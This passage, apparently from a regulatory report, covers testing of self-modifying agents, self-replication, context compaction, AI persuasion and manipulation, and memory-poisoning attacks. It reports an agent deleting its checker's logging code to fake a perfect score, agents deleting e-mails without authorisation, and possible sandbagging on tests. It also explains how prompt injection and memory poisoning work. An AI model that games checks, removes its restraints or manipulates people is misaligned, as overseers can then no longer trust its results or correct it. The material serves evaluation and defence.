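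The improvement probably came from what the agents had been reading. Of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook, 34 discussed security awareness. A forum full of bad advice might have had the opposite effect. The agents also stored what they learned in six kinds of location, including logs, program code and skill files. The researchers tested only the instruction file, because changes elsewhere were hard to reproduce. An inspector who checks only the folder marked "memory" could therefore miss most of the changes.

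### Scaffold and tools

An agent changes its scaffold by editing the code that runs it. If a version-control system outside the agent's reach saves every edit, an inspector can see which lines changed.

The best-known demonstration of self-modification is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help achieve its goals. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each rewrite instead of requiring a proof. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), practical versions of the Gödel machine became possible only with powerful language-model agents.

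The process starts with one simple coding agent, with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. The agent studies the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a feature that would help, and writes that feature into its own code. The modified agent then attempts a set of tasks. If it works and can still edit code, it joins an archive, from which the process picks the next agent to modify. Agents with high scores and few descendants are more likely to be picked, but every agent in the archive has some chance, because a poor version may lead to a good one later.

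After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human programmer might have made similar changes. For example, new code let the agent replace a single passage instead of a whole file, or make several attempts and choose the best.

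The underlying model, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing which agent to modify all stayed fixed, so the gains came entirely from the scaffold. These gains also carried over to another model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%. A regulator who reviewed only the model would have missed this difference of about 40 percentage points.

To test whether self-modification caused the gains, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original, unimproved agent made all the modifications. Its gains levelled off early. This is fair evidence that better agents made better changes, though only within one kind of task. Part of the measured gain also comes from selecting the highest-scoring agent. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Testers should therefore score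 a self-modified agent on tasks not used in the search.

In a separate run, the researchers asked the process to fix a fault in which the model pretended to use a tool and invented the result. To detect this, they had the scaffold log a marker whenever the agent really used a tool, and a hidden checker looked for imitations of the marker in the model's text. One agent reached a perfect score after two modifications because it had removed the code that logged the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The checker found nothing to flag, although the fault remained. The removal can be seen in the saved code changes but not in the score.

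*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. A survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own scaffold, especially its tools, while it works on a task. Testers of such a system have no pause between versions in which to step in.

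Regulators could adapt the Darwin Gödel Machine into a test. The testers give the agent access to its own scaffold, a fixed budget and an instruction to improve its performance, and compare it with an agent whose scaffold is locked. They also add a restraint that lowers performance, such as a permission check that delays every command. An agent that raises its score has shown a capability for self-improvement. If it also removes the check, it has shown a propensity to remove restraints, which should count for more in the review than a few extra points on the benchmark.

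Tools need a separate test because an agent may write or download one that is safe for the first task but harmful in the next. Liu and colleagues had agents write a tool, save it and then face a similar but sensitive task. The agents reused the tool with an unsafe outcome in 24% to 56% of 25 cases, depending on the model. In another 371 cases, the agents searched for existing code and found a repository containing malicious instructions, which they used 82% to 95% of the time. A safety warning cut that rate from 95% to 3% for Gemini 3 Pro but left one open model at 89%. Testers should therefore use the exact warning that the deployed system will have.

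### Weights

To change its own weights, an agent needs training data, settings and a training process that it can start, because it can't usefully edit billions of weights by hand.

In SEAL, the method that Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, introduced, a model writes its own training data. Suppose the model has weights $\theta$ and reads a passage of text. It writes a "self-edit" $E$, such as a list of facts that follow from the passage, and a training procedure uses this to produce new weights:

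$$\theta' = \text{Train}(\theta, E)$$

The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In an outer loop, the model writes five self-edits, or study notes, for each passage, and the researchers train it to write more like the one that led to the best answers. After two rounds of 50 passages each, the model was better at writing self-edits.

The model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 7 billion weights, at first answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training it on the passage alone barely helped, raising the score to 33.5%. Adding notes that the model wrote before the outer loop raised the score to 39.7%. With notes by the much larger GPT-4.1 instead, it scored 46.3%, and with notes that it wrote itself after the outer loop, it scored 47.0%.

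In a second experiment, a smaller model chose settings for its own training on visual puzzles. Its choices led to a correct answer 20% of the time before the outer loop and 72.5% of the time afterwards. The second figure is 29 of 40 attempts on eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because they were solvable with the right settings. The experiment shows that a model can learn to manage its own training, but gives little evidence of how well the method would work on harder problems.

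The model controls less than the name "self-adapting" suggests. In principle a self-edit could be any program, as *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out, but SEAL restricts it to training data and settings. The training procedure, the questions used to test the model and the rule for rewarding good edits all stay fixed. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a future model could write its own questions too. That would remove the main outside check on what it learns, so developers should have to state on their form who writes the questions.

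Inspectors can read SEAL's self-edits to see what the model trained itself on, but the effects of those edits are harder to see. As updates accumulated, the model got worse at questions about earlier passages, although nobody had trained it to forget them. An update about billing software could similarly weaken a model's refusal to share passwords. Testers therefore have to repeat the whole set of tests after an update, including those on subjects the update didn't cover.

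### Testing a path instead of a point

Each SEAL update took 30 to 45 seconds to apply and check, so one machine could make two to three thousand a day. No regulator could repeat a month-long review that often. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that testers should study how a learning system changes after release, instead of testing it only once beforehand.

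They distinguish systems that adapt within a session, through the context; across sessions, through a store of notes or skills; and through changes to the weights or the agent's architecture. All three fit one description. If $z$ is everything the system has retained and $x$ is a new request, the system draws its answer from the distribution

$$p(\cdot \mid z, x)$$

A frozen system has the same $z$ for every customer on every day. If a system keeps learning after release, $z$ differs from one customer to the next, and a test of the released version covers only the starting value.

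Pacchiardi and colleagues propose sandboxes in which testers put many copies of a system through long series of interactions. Some series follow a script, some use simulated customers who react to the system, and some let the system choose what to do next. At intervals, the testers switch off learning and measure what the system can do and tends to do. They can then use the records to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed copy's abilities and tendencies will change.

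For the coding assistant, testers might run 300 copies through 500 simulated tasks each and check after every 50 tasks whether each copy still respects its permission checks. If none of the 300 fails, statisticians' "rule of three" puts the true failure rate at no more than about $3/300$, or 1%, with 95% confidence. Across 20,000 customers, up to 200 assistants could still fail. The 1% limit holds only if the simulated customers resemble the real ones.

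Pacchiardi and colleagues themselves raise two deeper problems. A learning system may be chaotic, like the weather, so that two copies with almost identical histories end up behaving very differently. It may also have several stable patterns of behaviour and never enter the bad one in the sandbox. In both cases, one pair of diverging copies is enough to reveal the problem, but no number of well-behaved copies can rule it out. The risk is greater if an attacker is looking for the bad pattern.

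Pacchiardi and colleagues propose designing systems that testers can evaluate. Developers could choose update rules under which small differences shrink, limit how much a copy may learn before a reset, or add a circuit-breaker that pauses or reverses learning when forecasts become unreliable. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that existing filters on a system's inputs and outputs, which some people would rather rely on, may miss whatever the system learns later, because developers set them up on the released version.

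Nobody has yet shown that the proposed forecasts work for a whole agent over months of use. The resets are the most practical part of the proposal. A company that wipes its assistant's memory every 50 tasks keeps it much closer to the system the testers saw, but loses some of the benefit of learning.

### Building a successor

A model that helps to build the next model doesn't change itself, but it can still start the process that worries people most, recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. According to Life.ru's *ИИ начал помогать создавать собственных преемников*, a Russian news report on Anthropic's stock market filings, the company warned that mistakes one model makes while building another may also carry over to later generations.

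Testers measure the skills needed for self-modification with research-engineering tasks, such as making a training program run faster. *RE-Bench* (Wijk and colleagues, 2024) set seven such tasks for AI agents and human experts. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts with two hours per task, but the experts scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours in total. Those agents are long out of date, and Kinniment and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that the relevant abilities of public models were improving rapidly. The design is still useful because it shows whether an agent keeps making progress with more time.

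Engineering is also only part of research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two cases can't support a general conclusion, but they suggest that a high score on engineering tasks may overstate how much research an agent can do alone.

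### The developers' thresholds

The leading developers have each set thresholds for this ability, and most of them depend on the pace of research.

| Developer | Threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
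| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace, so that one year brings the progress that would otherwise take two |
| Google DeepMind | AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past, or could fully replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires stronger security against theft for a model at the High level. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

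An online critique, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that the measure of pace at the Critical level comes too late. At five times the normal speed, almost three years of progress would happen in the seven months before the halt. The critique also notes that self-improvement was the only tracked risk for which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card listed no outside evaluators. And OpenAI doesn't define a "generational" improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, judged OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and it isn't obvious whether such a model counts as a new generation.

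A superhuman research agent would trigger the halt immediately, which weakens the complaint about timing, but OpenAI hasn't said how it would recognise such an agent. The critique proposes halting development once an independent body measures a model's 50% time horizon at two months or more. This threshold is clearer on paper, but two months of work is more than 300 hours, and in May 2026 METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

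In September 2026 OpenAI announced an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. This seems close to the High threshold, but that threshold is set at the level of a mid-career engineer, and a system that needs well-defined tasks falls short of it.

Anthropic's position changed within weeks. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that in early November the company said in its investor prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said in an amendment on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had said in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model itself did not meet the threshold,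 "though this assessment is uncertain".

As Zinner notes, both statements can be true. The difference matters to regulators because a rule that applied to each model would not have covered Mythos 5.2, while a rule that applied to the developer would have taken effect. A rule for developers suits this ability better, since a company can speed up its research with a model it never releases.

### How much research AI already does

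Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. According to Life.ru, Anthropic also said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged that month. But in its September assessment, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace.

These figures are compatible. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, one task after another, the whole would take 74% as long as before. The speed-up would be

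$$\frac{1}{1-0.26} \approx 1.35$$

which is well short of two. Code is an even poorer guide, because researchers also spend time choosing questions, waiting for experiments and deciding what the results mean. Claude might speed up the other 74% as well, so the calculation doesn't set a ceiling. It does show why an official shouldn't read a share of work as a measure of pace.

All of these series come from the developers themselves. Anthropic chose what counts as leading a project and used its own models to rate the projects. A regulator could ask for a random sample of the projects and have outside researchers rate them without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how capable its models look, particularly while it is selling shares. However, Life.ru reports that the company admitted something unflattering to investors, that it hadn't always noticed in time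 when its own research sped up.

METR has since produced an outside estimate for Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. It saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

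Doubled progress is not quite the same as a doubling due to AI. Let the earlier pace be 1 and the present pace 2, and let $f$ be the share of the increase that is due to AI. Without AI the pace would be $2-f$, so AI multiplies it by

$$\frac{2}{2-f}$$

The multiple is 1.33 if AI accounts for half of the increase, 1.6 if it accounts for three quarters, and reaches Anthropic's threshold of 2 only if AI accounts for all of it. However, AI was already helping in the earlier period, so the true multiple may be higher. Applying the threshold requires estimating how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe. The METR estimate makes Anthropic's September finding less reassuring than it seemed, but the range is too wide to settle whether the company has crossed its threshold.

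### Copies

To copy itself without help, an agent must obtain its weights or some other access to its model, find a machine to run on, pay for the machine and keep running. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) turned these steps into 86 tasks in 20 groups for the UK AI Security Institute. Testing the steps separately means nobody has to release an agent to learn whether it could escape.

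Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models in the study, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this fell to 9 groups. Models could rent cloud servers and copy weights from poorly protected machines, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The study concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time.

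A test that requires only one success in ten attempts is generous. A model with a 6.7% chance of success on each attempt would pass half the time. This standard makes sense if the agent can keep trying unnoticed, but it overstates the danger if the first failed login sets off an alarm.

The institute's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) shows success rates on its self-replication tests rising from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. But to replicate itself, an agent has to complete every step in turn, and with a 60% chance of success at each step, it would complete four independent steps only 13% of the time. Officials should ask for a complete run in a sealed network as well as the scores for separate steps.

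These tests measure ability, but an agent that can copy itself may have no tendency to do so. Liu and colleagues have added a scenario that gives the agent a motive by repeatedly threatening it with termination. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets thresholds for self-improvement but not for autonomous replication, which it lists only as a subject for research because OpenAI considered the account of how replication would cause harm too undeveloped.

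The trace depends on what the agent copies. The weights of a leading model take up a lot of storage, so a developer can make theft much harder by limiting how fast data can leave its network. But a customer's copy of the coding assistant is only a small folder of scaffold code and a key to a model that runs elsewhere, and an agent could send both in a single message. The developer would then see only the key being used from an unfamiliar address, so the quickest way to stop the copy is to cancel the key.

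## Testing for context manipulation

Context manipulation can mean that an agent edits its own context, that it shapes what people believe, or that an outsider alters the agent's context. Each needs its own test, because a result on one is weak evidence about the others. For example, a system that summarises its own work faithfully may still be very persuasive, and a persuasive system may obey any instruction that a stranger hides in a web page.

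### How an agent edits its own context

When a session becomes too long for the model's context, the agent usually relies on compaction. It pauses while a model writes a summary, which then replaces the earlier text. *Slipstream* (2026) notes that compaction is now routine in long tasks and that agents often do it well before the context is full. Widely used coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex rely on it, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026).

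Other methods often accompany compaction. Pruning replaces old tool outputs with placeholders. Note-taking saves material to a file that the agent can reopen. Retrieval searches a store of notes for entries that resemble the current request and copies them into the context, so a note that the search never finds has no more effect than a deleted one.

Ordinary performance tests can miss what these methods lose. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) made leading models summarise at different points during long programming and research tasks. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But one set of tasks came with three rules against cheating: no copying the reference program, no using the internet and no submitting unoriginal work. On average, the first summary dropped about one rule, and by the tenth about two were missing.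 The agents could recover their progress by rereading their files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. A high score for long-range planning therefore doesn't show that an agent still has its instructions.

### Comparing the full record with the summary

The tester has to save the full record before the scaffold discards it, then list the instructions still in force and check which ones the summary kept. Next, the tester gives the same request to two copies of the agent, one with the full record and one with the summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measures the damage as

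$$\Delta = v(S, r) - v(H, r)$$

where $H$ is the full record, $S$ is the context after summarising, $r$ is a request that the rules forbid, and $v$ is the probability that the agent carries it out. Across seven models and nine tasks, violations rose from 0% with the full record to 30% after one summary. The rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. In a set of 405 summaries for five of the models, the agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept, and they broke 38% of those it had dropped.

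Some models behave well even when nobody has given them the rule, which makes a bad summary look harmless. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, correct for this with a measure they call effective retention:

$$ER = \frac{c_{\text{summary}} - c_{\text{none}}}{c_{\text{best}} - c_{\text{none}}}$$

$c_{\text{none}}$ is the share of cases in which the agent complies without having seen the rule, $c_{\text{summary}}$ is the share when the rule came before the summary, and $c_{\text{best}}$ is the share when the tester repeats the rule just after the summary. If these are 40%, 51% and 95%, then $ER = 11/55 = 0.2$. The summary has removed four fifths of the rule's effect, which a report giving only the 51% would not show.

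Wang and colleagues also ran a complete example. They asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to suggest e-mails for deletion, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". After about 100,000 tokens, the scaffold summarised the session. The researchers then used a scripted message to tell the agent to continue, but did not authorise any deletion.

| Stage | Sessions | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
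|---|---|---|
| Before the summary | 100 | 0 |
| After a summary that kept the instruction | 25 | 2 |
| After a summary that lost it | 75 | 28 |
| After a summary, with the user repeating the instruction | 100 | 13 |

Losing the instruction raised the rate from 8% to 37%. Repeating the instruction still left 13 violations (last row), so its loss wasn't the only problem. One likely reason is that a summary can also reword the task. In one session, the summary turned a request to suggest deletions into a plan to delete promotional mail.

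### Error or pattern

A summary has to leave things out, so a single lost instruction may be an accident. To find out, the tester can have the system summarise the same record many times. Suppose the coding assistant's record contains the rule "do not touch the billing code" and, nearby, a harmless rule of similar length about how to write dates. If 50 summaries lose the billing rule 30 times and the date rule 28 times, the system's summaries are unreliable in general. If they lose the date rule only 5 times, the gap is more than five times the standard error, and chance is unlikely to explain it.

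Some kinds of instruction are lost more often than others. Salle and colleagues found that, in real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Chen found that violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules particular to one organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for widely shared norms, such as protecting customers' personal data. Because of their training, models tend to refuse requests that break widely shared norms even without the rule. A test that uses only obvious dangers will therefore make a system look safer than it is, so officials should ask for one that uses the deployer's own rules.

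A pattern still doesn't show that a system tends to remove its restraints. Chen exchanged the models that wrote the summaries and found that one agent broke rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from another model's. The summariser was mostly responsible, because it tends to retain whatever helps the task proceed. A further comparison can test for a tendency to remove restraints. The tester includes one restriction that blocks the agent's quickest route and another that doesn't hinder the agent. If the summaries keep omitting the restriction that blocks the quickest route, the tester has evidence of this tendency, which belongs in the review of self-modification.

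### Trials of persuasion

Measuring how strongly a system influences people requires a controlled trial rather than a comparison of records. In the trial, researchers randomly assign participants to talk to the AI, to a human persuader or to neither.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, then rated it again. The effect is how much more their agreement shifted than that of people who chatted about a neutral subject.

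| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters chose the issues, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Further coaching, with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, didn't close the gap with the AI. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced almost 300 words at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

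In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. These results are reassuring about the effect of a single conversation on a distant election, but less so about decisions people make on the spot, such as sending money or approving a software release.

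The trial is also a limited measure of danger. Participants were paid to take part in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, and few people would talk to a stranger's chatbot for that long. In text, a canvasser also cannot use voice or manner.

### Separating manipulation from persuasion

A system that changes minds with good evidence would score as well in that trial as one that lies. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses a person's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. On this account, an attempt at manipulation does "process harm" even if it fails, while "outcome harm" occurs only if the person changes a belief or an action and is worse off for it.

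The study measured the two separately, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro when it was instructed to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, guilt or false urgency. Others talked to the same model when it had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive. The rest read cards that argued for one side. The table gives the share of people who switched to the side that the model or the cards favoured, out of those who began on the other side. These shares are calculated from the study's counts.

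| Subject | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Akbulut and colleagues report such results as odds ratios. For investments, 327 people switched and 175 did not when the model had instructions to manipulate, compared with 153 and 282 for the cards, so the ratio is

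$$\frac{327/175}{153/282} \approx 3.4$$

An official shouldn't read this as 3.4 times as many people. The share who switched slightly less than doubled.

In the policy conversations, researchers found manipulative cues in 30.3% of the model's responses when it was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it wasn't. The model changed people's opinions about as often either way, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Testers therefore need to measure both cues and changes in opinion, because counting cues is a poor way to predict success, and success alone doesn't show which methods the model used.

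The cue counts are also less reliable than they appear, because they came from another model that was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones. The comparison group read cards instead of talking to anyone, so part of the model's advantage may come from conversation itself. Results differed between subject areas, and usually between India and the other two countries, so a developer can't assume that a general-purpose system's results with British voters hold for Indian investors.

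Hackenburg and colleagues offer a simpler warning sign, the accuracy of the system's claims. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants thought the system had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. A persuasion test should therefore include a fact-check of the transcripts, because participants can't be relied on to notice false claims.

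### Google's capability level

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Under the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the harmful manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale. Google calls this level exploratory. It recommends protecting such a model's weights against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, but considers more expensive security unjustified because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself in other ways.

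The definition gives no figure for "substantially", so outsiders can't apply it to a trial result. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model was more effective than material produced without AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models. It also didn't reach the alert threshold, which Google sets below the level itself.

A few months later, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request for persuasion on subjects such as radicalisation, even without tricks to get past its safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost always refused. This is compatible with Google's finding, because Google measured the effect of persuasion, while Kowal and colleagues measured models' willingness to attempt it. For a regulator worried about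 misuse, willingness is more urgent and much easier to fix.

### What the European ban requires

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans placing certain manipulative AI systems on the market, putting them into service or using them. To prove a violation, an authority has to establish several things together.

| What the authority must show | What a trial can contribute |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Counts of manipulative cues and false claims in transcripts |
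| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Choices with money at stake, and checks on what participants understood |
| People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | A comparison with a control group |
| The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Very little |

The last condition is the hardest to test. Akbulut and colleagues measured small losses and commitments because researchers can't ethically inflict serious harm on participants. An authority would have to add evidence from actual use, such as complaints or financial records, or argue that the small losses are evidence of larger ones.

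Control groups also can't identify which people a model influenced. If 65% of people switch investments after talking to the model and 35% do so after reading cards, the model probably accounts for about 30 switches per 100 people. Not knowing which 30 matters less because the article also covers harm to groups. The article doesn't always require intent either, since a distorting effect is enough. However, it bans a practice, not an ability, so a test in which a model manipulates people on researchers' instructions shows what the model can do but not whether any product on the market breaks the law.

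### Attacks by outsiders

Prompt injection works because models receive instructions and data as one stream of text, so they may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. In memory poisoning, the agent stores text that an attacker planted, and the text takes effect in a later session.

Hijacking an agent within a session and planting an instruction in its memory call for different tests. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) explains that established benchmarks such as AgentDojo and InjecAgent place a hostile instruction in a tool's output and measure whether it hijacks the agent in the same session. An agent could pass these tests while saving the instruction for a later session. The paper's benchmark therefore checks whether the agent stores the planted text, then whether the agent retrieves it in a later session.

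Published attack success rates depend heavily on where the test begins. If an agent stores 80% of planted entries, later retrieves half of those, and acts on 60% of what it retrieves, the attack succeeds $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 24\%$ of the time. A test that began after retrieval would give 60% for the same agent. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that an earlier study reported success rates above 95% for planting entries and above 70% for most of the resulting attacks, but largely in idealised conditions.

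*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without special defences. Poisoned memories pushed their answers towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. The same agents answered 91% to 97% of tasks correctly when their memories were clean, so high accuracy on ordinary tasks did not show that an agent could resist poisoning.

A useful report gives the rate for each stage and measures how well the agent still does its normal work, because an agent that ignored every document would resist every attack. *MemoryDojo* (2026) measures both across five memory systems. Those systems differ in what they store and how they search it, so the results apply to the whole system rather than the model alone. A developer that supplies only the model therefore can't give a customer a meaningful resistance score for the finished agent.

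Even a system with a low attack success rate on a published benchmark is weakly protected, because attackers can keep trying and change their methods when one fails, while the benchmark stays the same until someone updates it.

### Trigger or security requirement

Resistance to attack should be a security requirement, because a trigger based on it would miss a powerful system with good defences. The requirement should apply to any agent that reads material from strangers and can do something harmful. Because some attacks will get through, it should also limit what a hijacked agent can do, for example by having a person approve payments.

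Lost instructions also mostly call for a design requirement, because they are easy to restore. Chen found no increase in violations when a rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that scaffolds usually protect from summarising. The increase was 33 to 50 points when the rule came from a user, a memory entry or a tool. Reinserting the rules after each summary brought violations back to 0% and added about 47 tokens, though Chen also reports cases in which simple versions of this repair fail. A regulator can require developers to keep restraints outside the summary and to show test results with and without compaction.

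Influence over people is the only sense of context manipulation that suits a capability trigger. But a rule for systems that "persuade better than experts" would probably now cover most leading models, since Hackenburg and colleagues' results come from six models by four developers, and officials would have no way to choose among them. A better trigger would combine the size of the effect with the system's affordances, such as how many people it can contact, how fast it may write and whether it advises on money, health or votes. The AI's lead collapsed at human speed, which suggests that regulators could make a limit on message length and speed a condition of approval.

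Voters and donors are a poor substitute for an agent's own overseers, but a developer could test the agent's influence on its overseers directly. Reviewers would examine 200 pieces of work by the coding assistant, half of which contained a serious fault that the assistant had encountered. All reviewers would have their usual tools and time, but some would see only the logs, while others would also see the assistant's report. If they approved 10% of the faulty work from the logs alone and 30% with the report, the report would have misled them in about one in five faulty cases. The result would depend on the assistant treating the exercise as ordinary work, since an assistant that recognised the test might report every fault.

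## Checking whether test results can be trusted

A system that completes a task without cheating has shown that it can do the task. A failure is harder to interpret. The coding assistant might fail to improve its own scaffold because it lacks the skill, but it might also have run out of computing budget, faced a broken task, had too few attempts, or recognised the test and held back. Officials have to address these other explanations before relying on a finding that a capability is absent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. A more realistic goal is the narrower finding that the system failed under stated conditions, despite having a fair chance to succeed.

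### How hard the testers tried

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists the usual methods of elicitation. Testers can improve the prompts, add tools, build a better scaffold, choose the best of several answers, or have several copies of a model criticise each other. The institute cites research in which such methods helped as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. Twenty times is more than the tenfold gap between the European and Californian compute thresholds.

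The clearest published case concerns the amount of computation an agent may use on a task. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, researchers raised the limit on cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. The leading models' 80% time horizon, the length of task they can complete 80% of the time, rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. A law covering systems with an 80% time horizon of at least 8 hours would apply to these models based on the second test but not the first. No model finished AISI's 32-step network attack with a limit below 30 million tokens.

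Low token limits make test results least reliable on long tasks. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. A regulator would therefore learn almost nothing about planning from a 40-hour test with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The budget $B$ in the draft definition of long-range planning covers only what testers spend on modifying a system, so the regulator also needs to set a budget for each run.

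Officials should ask whether the score was still rising when testing stopped. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. On these tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes $\log_2 25 \approx 4.6$ doublings, so each would add about 5.4 points. At that rate, the model would reach 50% at around 650 million tokens. That extrapolation is too long to rely on, but it shows why a score of 30% that is still rising is poor evidence that a model can't reach 50%.

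Cost is a weak reason to stop a test early. At 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average, so a thousand would cost about $10,000. But more computation doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The gains seem largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

Feedback also affects scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers in one run. In half of the runs on their main benchmarks, they told the model whether each answer was correct. Someone attacking a server often gets this kind of feedback, but someone planning a business usually doesn't. A test should give the model the same kind of feedback it would get in the use that worries the regulator.

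Testers can also go wrong by adjusting prompts until they suit the particular tasks in the test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of public bodies in nine countries and the EU, recommends dividing the tasks into three sets: a handful for exploring, about 70–80% of the rest for tuning the system, and the remainder for the final score only.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, points out that a claim about capability with no account of the elicitation is really a claim about one test configuration. A regulator should require a record that includes:

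- the exact model version, scaffold, tools and settings, with a check that the model performs about as well as the developer's published scores suggest;
- every configuration the testers tried, including those they discarded, and its results;
- the limits on tokens, time and attempts, with scores at several budgets;
- the state of the safeguards, and any attempts to get round them;
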